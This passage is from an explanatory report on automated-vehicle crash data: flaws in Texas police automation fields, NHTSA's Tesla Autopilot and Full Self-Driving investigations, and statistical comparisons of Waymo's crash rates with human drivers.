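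The best check would be to look for each of the 156 crashes in the federal reports. In 2024 the General Order still covered even the most minor ADS crashes, so almost every genuine one should appear in them. Somvanshi and colleagues didn't do this, and nobody else seems to have published such a comparison.

Of the 1,148 crashes recorded as Level 2, 594 (52%) happened in towns with between 25,000 and 49,999 people, compared with 9% of the Level 1 crashes. One or a few police departments probably entered Level 2 routinely, since there is no obvious reason why drivers in towns of that size would have half of the state's Level 2 crashes. The ethnicity figures also suggest a local cluster, since 55% of the people in the Level 2 group were Hispanic, compared with 29% in the Level 1 group.

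The team's listed variables include town size and ethnicity. A model could use these to identify reports from those departments and label those reports Level 2, without learning anything about automation. It would do well on more reports from the same places and badly in the rest of Texas.

The same problem affects simpler uses of the data. FVF Law Firm used Texas records from March 2023 to December 2024 to find which cities and makes had the most crashes involving driver assistance. The firm warns that the data don't explicitly show whether the system or the driver was at fault. A city could also rank highly just because its officers fill in the automation fields more often.

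Somvanshi and colleagues acknowledge that reporting may be inconsistent, particularly at the higher levels, and that using a single year of data from one state limits how widely their findings apply. Even correct labels might not make the models much more useful. If two drivers in identical cars hit the back of a truck on the same wet interstate, one with lane centering and adaptive cruise control on and the other with both off, their police forms could match in every field except the automation level. A model can estimate which level is more common in such crashes, but it cannot use those matching fields to distinguish between the two drivers.

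### Better ways to find the level

Investigators and researchers have at least four other ways to find the automation level, and some of them give only the equipped level.

| Method | Equipped level | Engaged level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding the vehicle identification number | Often, for features fitted at the factory | No |
| Reading recorder or manufacturer data | Usually | Yes, if the data include the system's status |
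| Linking police and company reports | Often, from the identification number | ADS or Level 2, if the company knows |
| Using a language model to read narratives | Only if the narrative mentions it | Only as well as the writer knew it |

The vehicle identification number is the easiest option because it is already on most police reports. A database can use it to look up the features that came with the car, so it could fill in the equipment field automatically and flag improbable entries, such as Level 4 for a family car built with nothing more advanced than cruise control. Optional packages and software that owners buy later are harder to identify this way. Robotaxis built from ordinary cars, such as Waymo's Jaguars, are also harder because the number might identify only the original model.

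Unlike decoding, recorder data can show which automation level was engaged, if the recorder logs which system was on. To get the data, investigators need access to the vehicle or help from the manufacturer, and usually the owner's consent or a court order. (A later section covers recorder rules in other countries.) Collecting this data for every crash in Texas would be far too much work, but checking a random sample of a few hundred would give the first real estimate of how often officers record the wrong level. Analysts could use that estimate to correct the statewide totals.

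Linking police and company reports is more practical for serious crashes. In the Clute crash, Tesla's report showed that the system was on. A police report on the same crash could add the officer's account of the scene, the contributing factors and any charges. NHTSA can match the two using the full identification number and date. Matching is harder for outside researchers, who work from the redacted public files. The model, month and time of day may be enough to find the right crash in a small place like Clute, but several police reports could fit in Houston.

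A missing match doesn't prove that the system was off, because the company files are incomplete. They don't cover Level 1, so linking couldn't verify the largest group in the Texas study.

The two kinds of report also define engagement differently. The Texas form refers to the time of the crash and has no equivalent of NHTSA's 30-second window. If a driver took control ten seconds before hitting a barrier, the company would correctly report Level 2. The officer should enter Level 0 but can't for a car equipped with automation.

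Language models could help analyze the narrative in the police report, where officers describe what they think happened. A language model should be better than Palit and colleagues' simple text mining at distinguishing "the driver said Autopilot was on" from "the driver said the car had Autopilot but denied using it", which a keyword search could easily confuse. It could also identify whether the claim came from the driver, a witness or the car's data. But in a case like the Clute crash, where the police may never have learned that the system was on, the narrative might contain no evidence of it.

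Texas could improve its police reports without new technology by letting officers enter Level 0 for a car that has automation. An officer who knows the system was off could then record that.

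## The Autopilot investigation: from crash records to a recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars because the controls in Autopilot might not stop drivers from misusing it. NHTSA had been investigating for more than two years. A defect case usually starts with a preliminary evaluation. If that finds enough evidence of a defect, the agency upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, for which it gathers more data and often runs its own tests. It then either closes the case or presses for a recall. If the agency later doubts that the repair works, it can open a recall query.

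### Crashes at emergency scenes

The case began with eleven crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at scenes where first responders were already working. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), which opened the investigation that August, notes that most happened after dark, at scenes marked by warnings such as flashing lights, flares and cones. Autopilot, or its adaptive cruise control alone, was on during every approach. Ten of the eleven crashes predated the General Order, which was about six weeks old when the investigation opened, so the order can't have contributed much to starting the case.

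By June 2022, NHTSA had added six crashes and dropped one because the parked vehicle was out of traffic with no lights on. According to its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), one of the six came from a General Order report and two from Tesla's answers to a request for information. The other three happened after the investigation opened.

In the crashes with video, drivers could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Detailed data from eleven of the crashes showed that the drivers took no evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, although all of them had their hands on the wheel. In nine of these eleven cars, Autopilot gave no visual or audible prompt to pay attention until the final minute before impact, and in four of those nine it gave none at all during its last period of use.

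Those details shifted attention from careless drivers to the car's design. Most of the drivers seem to have kept their hands on the wheel, which was what Autopilot checked for, but a person can do that while looking at a phone. If they had instead ignored repeated warnings, Tesla could reasonably have blamed them. NHTSA argued that misuse doesn't rule out a defect when the design makes the misuse foreseeable. Because a Level 2 system depends on the driver to supervise it, its design has to help the driver do so.

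On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact. A crash record limited to the moment of impact could therefore have listed a person as driving, which is a good argument for the General Order's 30-second window.

### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA also looked beyond crashes at emergency scenes. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. For 446 crashes up to August 2022, investigators studied vehicle video, event data recorders and data logs. They found the other 510, which happened later, through General Order reports. For those, they relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only some.

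| NHTSA's conclusion | Detailed review | General Order review | Total | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled the steering by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta crash | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
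| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), treats the crashes in the first three rows as the relevant pattern. These rows contain 467 crashes, including 13 fatal ones that killed 14 people. The agency set aside the other 489.

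In the third-row crashes, the driver turned the wheel just enough to cancel Autosteer, the steering function, while the cruise control stayed on. The car dropped from Level 2 to Level 1, apparently without the driver noticing, and drifted out of its lane. In the detailed review, 43 of these 55 crashes happened less than five seconds after the override. The five-second reporting window that the car industry proposed in 2026 might have excluded some of the other 12.

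The fatal crashes show why raw reports should be read with caution. Of the 14 in the General Order review, only four were part of the defect pattern. Another vehicle was at fault in four, and four more were unrelated or happened without Autopilot fully engaged. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further reports of fatal crashes with one of Tesla's systems engaged. Those reports deserve a follow-up, but given the earlier record, some may well be unrelated to a defect.

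### How NHTSA recognised inattention

In 211 frontal crashes, NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This is the closest figure it published to a total count of inattentive drivers. The judgement is based on how long the hazard had been in view, which NHTSA could work out for only 109 of the crashes.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
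| --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

At 70 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs roughly 385 feet to stop. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in under four seconds. An attentive driver could therefore probably have stopped for a stationary obstacle in the 59 crashes with at least five seconds' visibility. Many of the 42 crashes in the next group are less clear, though braking would still have reduced the speed at impact.

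Logs and recorders also showed what drivers did in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78% the driver didn't steer or steered that late. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

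This is indirect evidence of inattention, based on what drivers failed to do. It also leaves out everyone who noticed a hazard and braked, so it can't show how often Autopilot users stop watching the road. That gap would seriously weaken a safety comparison with other cars, but it is less of a problem for a defect finding, because the agency had to show that a foreseeable kind of misuse was causing avoidable crashes and that the design allowed it.

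### Which evidence did the work

The closing summary lists the sources of the 467 crashes. Many crashes appeared in more than one source, so the rows add up to more than 467.

| Source | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 12 | 2 |
| Tesla, as manufacturer | 259 | 11 |
| Early warning reports of deaths and injuries | 10 | 3 |
| General Order or media reports | 421 | 9 |
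| Total without duplicates | 467 | 13 |

Without the General Order, NHTSA would probably have found far fewer of these crashes. Complaints and the older early warning system contributed very little. Warranty claims would have been no better, since Tesla found only nine that might be related.

NHTSA needed more than the basic entries in a General Order report to establish why the crashes happened. Video showed how long a hazard was visible, and logs showed when the driver braked and whether Autopilot had given a warning. NHTSA also requested information from Tesla and twelve other manufacturers and did its own test drives. It found that Autopilot was unusual in resisting a driver's attempts to steer and then switching Autosteer off, whereas the other systems it tested paused their steering and resumed it automatically. The agency concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver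 with a system that encouraged a lot of trust, partly through its name.

When a General Order crash had no video or logs, investigators used the narrative's list of available data to decide how confident to be in their assessment. Tesla almost always redacts these narratives in the public files, so an outside researcher couldn't have repeated this part of the work.

The Katy crash mentioned earlier shows why logs matter even when a driver says which automation level was engaged. The Tesla's driver said that driver assistance was on, but the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Both accounts can be true, but the driver's account doesn't explain why the car didn't slow down, and the override does.

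### The recall and Tesla's reply

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began in October 2023. On December 5, Tesla decided to recall 2,031,220 vehicles, and it filed the recall a week later. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as controls that may not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent misuse, and states that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. NHTSA has since described its analysis as aligned with Tesla's recall report. That is fair for the wording of the defect, but it leaves out Tesla's disagreement.

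Tesla argued publicly that Autopilot made its customers safer. EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* quotes Tesla's figures for the last quarter of 2022, one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.4 million without it. Even a sound comparison wouldn't have ruled out a defect, and this one is weaker than it looks because Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, where crashes per mile are lower anyway. According to NHTSA, Tesla's published rates also typically count only crashes that set off an air bag, a seat belt pre-tensioner or a similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an air bag deployment.

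### Whether the remedy worked

NHTSA closed the investigation on April 25, 2024 and opened a recall query the same day. The recall remedy was a software update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides into five parts.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
| --- | --- |
| Drivers didn't notice that steering had switched off | Optional setting under which an accidental override also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
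| Drivers used Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other controls |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as it was on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later | One-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs |
| Warnings were easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

The first change was off by default in cars already on the road, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could switch it on or off while driving. With the cabin camera covered, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* quotes Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving safety, as saying that Tesla tried to get away with doing as little as possible.

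NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also counts 20 crashes of updated cars, mostly from General Order reports. Nine were frontal, six were on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override. All three original crash types therefore recurred after the update, but the counts don't show whether they became less common. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the update. NHTSA doesn't collect this exposure data through the General Order.

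NHTSA (2024) granted Tesla an extension until August 28, 2024 to finish its answers. By January 2026, Tesla had installed the update in nearly 99% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure measures only installation. Whether the query is still open in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

### When the system is the driver

The process that led to Avride's August 2026 recall, described earlier, was much shorter. If Avride's system had been Level 2, NHTSA would have had to ask whether the safety monitors were paying attention and whether the design encouraged them not to. Because it was an ADS, the agency could examine the driving directly. Avride had to change how the car drove, while Tesla's remedy for Autopilot mostly changed how the car supervised its driver.

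General Order reports work quite well for an ADS case like this one because they include minor crashes. Under the Level 2 rules, NHTSA might never have received reports of most of Avride's crashes.

Two Waymo recalls show a limit of those reports. In May 2025 the company recalled about 1,200 robotaxis because older software could run into gates, chains and similar barriers. These impacts counted as crashes even when nobody was hurt. In December 2025 Waymo filed another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Passing a bus without hitting anything isn't a crash under the General Order's definition, so the evidence had to come from other sources, including video from school buses in Austin.

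In a similar case, NHTSA took up a petition in October 2026 alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petition's evidence is three links to videos, and NHTSA lists no crashes. If the cars were Level 2, the agency would presumably also have to consider why the driver hadn't slowed down.

### The Full Self-Driving investigations

Tesla classifies Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as Level 2, but the system turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, so it can make many of the same mistakes as a robotaxi. According to autoevolution's *What Is Behind the Massive Tesla FSD Recall*, a 2023 recall of the system came out of the Autopilot investigation.

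In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four General Order reports as the reason, including one on a pedestrian's death. When the agency sought renewal of the order in 2026, it said Level 2 reports had informed "numerous" investigations, and this case is the clearest support for that claim.

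When the agency upgraded the case in March 2026, it had nine crashes, seven of them with General Order numbers. In 2024 the suspected defect was a failure to react properly to poor visibility, but NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes it as a failure to detect that the cameras can't see well and to warn the driver. That theory applies to a Level 2 system, which has a driver to warn. For a driverless car, the question would be whether it slowed down or stopped safely by itself.

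Tesla told NHTSA that an update to its detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. Tesla began developing the update on June 28, 2024, the day after it filed a General Order report on a fatal crash from November 2023. The timing may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the seven-month reporting delay could have held back the update. Tesla also said that limits in its internal data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency is examining six more crashes that may be related (Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

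In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for mileage in each driving mode and all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun dropping radar in 2021 to rely on cameras alone. The letter also covers 15 marketing claims by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, with answers due on August 12, according to a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). Marketing matters in a Level 2 case because it affects how closely drivers think they need to watch the road. As of December 2026, the investigation appears to be still open, with no recall.

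Crash reports played a smaller part in the other investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025 after cars using Full Self-Driving ran red lights and entered oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents. Of these, 44 came from owners' complaints, and only three of those were crashes. The other 14, including 11 crashes, came from General Order and media reports. If a driver brakes in time when the car starts through a red light, there is no crash to report, but the driver may well complain.

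The alleged fault is in the system's own driving, as it would be for an ADS. But because a driver is supposed to be supervising, NHTSA is asking whether the car makes these moves too unexpectedly for the driver to have a real chance to intervene. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

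In January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that keyword searches of its own records for similar incidents had returned a great deal of unrelated material and that 8,313 records still needed manual review, according to an extension record from NHTSA (2026). The agency gave Tesla until February 23 to answer its question about those incidents. It is unconfirmed whether NHTSA has since upgraded or closed the case.

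## Waymo: comparing reported crashes with human driving

NHTSA could press Tesla for the Autopilot recall without knowing whether Teslas on Autopilot crashed more often than other cars. But crash reports alone aren't enough to determine whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incident surveillance, which looks for failures worth following up, from comparative evaluation, which measures one system against another. Surveillance can work with an incomplete set of crashes, because a dozen similar ones may be enough to reveal a fault. Evaluation requires counting the same kind of crash on both sides, knowing how many miles each side drove, and checking that the driving was similar. A company can do well on one and badly on the other. Waymo, for example, recalled its robotaxis over how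 they handled gates, chains and school buses while its published crash rates were well below those of human drivers.

Outsiders can try to compare Waymo's reported crashes with human driving because Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

### From reports to a rate

The basic calculation divides one crash rate by another:

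Rate ratio = (ADS crashes ÷ ADS miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

A ratio of 1 means that automated cars and human drivers crash equally often per mile, and 0.5 means that the automated cars crash half as often. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study whose data problems an earlier section described, provides the data to calculate this ratio for Waymo. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 crashes that a person would plausibly have reported to the police, over 49.957 million miles. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements over 221,992 million miles.

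- Waymo: 64 ÷ 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles
- Human drivers: 901,525 ÷ 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles
- Rate ratio: 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32, or 68% lower

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64.

The count of 64 Waymo crashes could easily have been 55 or 75 by chance, so the ratio needs a confidence interval. The usual method uses the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of the square root of (1/64 + 1/901,525), or 0.125. Multiplying that by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of 1.28. Dividing and multiplying 0.32 by this factor gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, the same as the published one. Waymo's crash rate was therefore probably between 60% and 75% lower than the human rate. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, so adding more human data would hardly narrow the interval.

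By the same formula, the estimates for the smaller cities are very uncertain. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly above the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes, and the interval runs from about a quarter of the human rate to four times it. In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes and a rate 35% below the human one, with an interval from 4% to 56% below.

Both sides of the comparison must also count crashed vehicles, because a two-car collision is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo illustrates this with national figures for 2022, which work out at 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet normally records one crashed vehicle per crash, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look much worse than it was.

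### Which crashes to count

The interval covers only chance. Deciding which crashes to include can matter far more, as the driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample show.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All in the cleaned federal data | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable, including doubtful cases | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
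| Clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is misleading because the General Order required Waymo to report scrapes that few people would report to the police. Teoh and colleagues read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car hadn't had expensive sensors and a well-known company's name on it. At least two of the three reviewers had to agree. They included the doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's crash count.

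Their judgement is subjective, but the federal reports give it some support. The reports recorded police involvement in 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest.

Waymo avoids most of this judgement by choosing outcomes that are easier to recognise in both sets of records, such as air bag deployments. The two analyses also build their human benchmarks differently.

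| What has to match | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Police-reportable crashes | Injuries, serious injuries and air bag deployments |
| Place | Whole urban areas | Counties, weighted toward the parts where Waymo drives most |
| Road type | No interstates or freeways | No freeways |
| Vehicle type | All vehicles, over 90% of urban miles being by passenger vehicles | Passenger vehicles |

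### Waymo's results to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the crashes on those miles with state police records and official mileage estimates.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
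| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Air bag deployment in the company's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

An injury to anyone counts, whoever caused the crash. A collision like the one in Miami Beach, where a cyclist hit by another car slid into a stopped Waymo, would count against Waymo if it happened in one of the five areas. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was parked in a proper space, because such vehicles aren't counted in police records either.

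In the injury row, Waymo raises the human rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This means multiplying the police-reported number by about 1.47. The adjustment is a national average, and Waymo accepts that under-reporting may differ between cities. Without it, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. The other rows have no such adjustment, so they probably understate the human rates.

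The reduction varies a lot with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected at the human rate, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93 expected. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, of which it had 88 against 169 expected. A robotaxi can do less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the car ahead.

### Deaths

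Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The IIHS figures show roughly why. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about one in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. They had none, but there was a one-in-three chance of that even at the human rate.

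Over 271 million miles, the expected number of fatal crashes rises to about six. By an exact calculation for rare events, Waymo could show a statistically significant reduction only if its cars had been in at most one fatal crash, including crashes caused by others. Even six may be too high an expected number, because the human figure includes fast suburban roads, where crashes are more likely to kill.

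The result for serious injuries is stronger. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The count may be slightly low, because Waymo takes these severities from police reports and lists the severity as "unknown" if it doesn't get the report in time. Three more cases would double Waymo's rate but still leave it about 90% below the human rate.

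A system that prevented so many serious injuries probably prevented deaths as well. But there have been too few serious crashes to establish how much it reduced the death rate, and deaths might result from rare failures that hardly affect the injury rate. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results depend on the simulation being realistic and cover only crashes that human drivers had, not any new kinds that the software might cause.

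### Insurance claims and crash types

Insurance claims can capture crashes that are not reported to police, because people who want compensation have a reason to file. According to Waymo's summary, a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims, over 3.8 million driverless miles.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a later study of 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally. Compared with drivers of recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the average car explains very little of Waymo's advantage. Waymo collaborated on this study too, but claims are a separate source of evidence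 from its federal crash reports.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. It can therefore include every company that files ADS reports, but it can't show whether any of them crash more or less often than people. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, 0.19 to 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

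The second finding is a useful check on the IIHS study, which found that Waymo rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. IIHS worked out who hit whom from the companies' written narratives. When Jang had a language model do the same, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the form's damage fields showed that it was. The model seems to have favoured the operator because it relied on the narratives. Jang therefore used the damage fields for the main result and still found the pattern.

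An older study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) is less favourable to automation. As Jang summarises it, they matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and nearly twice as likely when turning. Because the sample combined ADS with driver assistance, these results can't be attributed to driverless cars alone. Without mileage data, it is also hard to tell whether the vehicles perform worse at dusk or just drive more then. The findings were a good reason in 2024 to look more closely at those conditions, but they are weak evidence about Waymo's current cars.

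### How well the objections hold up

Waymo supplies the crash reports, the mileage and the analysis, so it could in principle influence the result at every stage. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and it publishes the federal report number of each crash it counts, so others can repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is also independent evidence, although Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped write a checklist for such research with several Waymo researchers.

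IIHS still relied on Waymo's mileage figures. But to hide a crash rate equal to that of human drivers, Waymo would have had to overstate its miles about threefold, claiming 50 million when it had driven 16 million. An error that large seems very unlikely. An audit would still be worthwhile, especially if regulators start basing decisions on the mileage.

The choice of benchmark is a bigger source of disagreement. Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.28. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains nearly all the gap between the two benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but only a small part of it in San Francisco. Much of the rest is probably geography. Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, while IIHS uses the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark seems closer to the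 driving its cars actually do, but a benchmark this sensitive to location deserves some suspicion. Using the unadjusted IIHS figure would reduce Waymo's advantage on injury crashes in San Francisco from 90% to 48%.

People also object that the average driver is too low a standard because the average includes drunk and distracted people. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't show how its cars compare with a sober, attentive driver, and nobody has reliable mileage data for such drivers. Teoh and colleagues similarly argue that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't by itself make a deployment "safe".

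Easier roads could explain some of the difference. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower roads should make injuries less likely, though busy city streets often have more crashes per mile. Waymo's weighting by location partly accounts for this, but it can't adjust for the time of day, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Both analyses exclude freeways, so they don't show whether Waymo is safe there, a question that became pressing when California barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

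Many robotaxis also have no occupants who could be injured. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause an injury. Empty cars affect the injury rate, but air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo's air bag rate is also 82% lower, so the air bag comparison is probably the best single figure Waymo publishes.

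Waymo says the General Order requires it to report every crash with an alleged injury, which seems slightly too broad since the rules changed in 2025. If a driver bumps into a stopped Waymo, causes $600 of damage and complains of a sore neck without going to hospital, the order no longer requires a report. Waymo drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026, so the change affects a large part of its record. Air bag crashes have been reportable throughout, and the IIHS data end before the change, so missing reports can't explain the air bag or IIHS results.

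### Why the method fails for Level 2

Waymo's driverless mileage closely matches the driving in which its cars could have had a reportable crash. The equivalent for a Level 2 system is the number of miles driven with the system engaged. The total mileage of cars equipped with the system isn't a substitute, because some owners use it every day and others never do. Companies don't have to report either mileage figure.

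Mileage data alone wouldn't be enough to compare companies' safety, because manufacturers miss some crashes, and those with poor telemetry miss more. Dividing an incomplete crash count by accurate mileage would make a company look safer the more crashes it missed.

Crash counts and mileage also fail to match when drivers take over just before impact. The General Order counts crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after the driver switches the system off, but a log of engaged miles leaves out the distance driven in that time. Suppose a driver covers 100 miles with the system on at 60 mph and turns it off ten times. A crash in the half mile after each switch-off would still count as Level 2, so the log omits 5 miles of manual driving in which crashes count. Because people often take over when something is going wrong, those 5 miles could have a disproportionate share of the crashes.

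Even a perfect count of crashes would measure the driver and the system together, since the driver prevents some crashes the system would otherwise have and may cause others by relying on it too much.

### Tesla's mileage comparisons

Tesla can measure the miles driven with its system engaged, so its comparisons avoid one of these problems, but they still have to cover similar roads and count similar outcomes. The late-2022 figures quoted earlier make Autopilot look about 3.5 times as safe as driving without it.

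A hypothetical example shows how much of that could come from the choice of road. Suppose Autopilot has no effect on safety, and every Tesla has 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 1.0 on other roads.

| | Share of miles on highways | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot on | 90% | 0.28 | 3.6 million |
| Autopilot off | 30% | 0.76 | 1.3 million |

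Autopilot would look 2.7 times as safe even if it prevented no crashes. The real shares may be different, and Autopilot may well prevent some crashes, but Tesla's averages don't show whether the difference comes from that or from drivers using it on easier roads. Drivers may also switch it off when traffic or weather gets difficult, which moves the riskiest miles into the manual total.

Tesla claims nine times fewer major collisions for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also works on city streets. The highway problem should therefore be smaller, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Tesla's crash figures typically cover only air bag deployments and similar events. If the human figure included every police-reported crash, only 18% of which involve an air bag deployment, a ninefold advantage would shrink to about 1.6-fold. If it included only air bag crashes, this correction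 wouldn't be needed. Either way, the comparison would also need drivers of similar ages in similarly new cars.

Waymo lists the federal crash reports behind its numbers, and outsiders can dispute its benchmark. Tesla withholds almost every narrative from its Level 2 crash reports, so outsiders often can't check which crashes belong in its count.

### What a mileage field would allow

In May 2026, NHTSA declined to collect mileage, partly because it doesn't use the General Order to compare companies. It also argued that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies.

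IIHS had asked for monthly mileage by location, and its study recommends separating driverless from supervised miles. If the mileage reports also gave the engaged automation level, NHTSA could calculate separate crash rates for Level 3 and Level 4. Mileage would also serve the order's existing purpose of surveillance, because NHTSA could tell whether a company's crashes had tripled because its fleet had grown or because a software update had made the cars worse. In its defect work, NHTSA has already asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage to judge whether the recall remedy had worked.

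Reporting mileage could be a small burden for ADS companies. NHTSA expects 67 of them to file reports, so a monthly mileage report from each would add 804 reports a year, compared with the 9,574 crash reports it already expects. Companies that operate their own fleets presumably know how far their cars drive.

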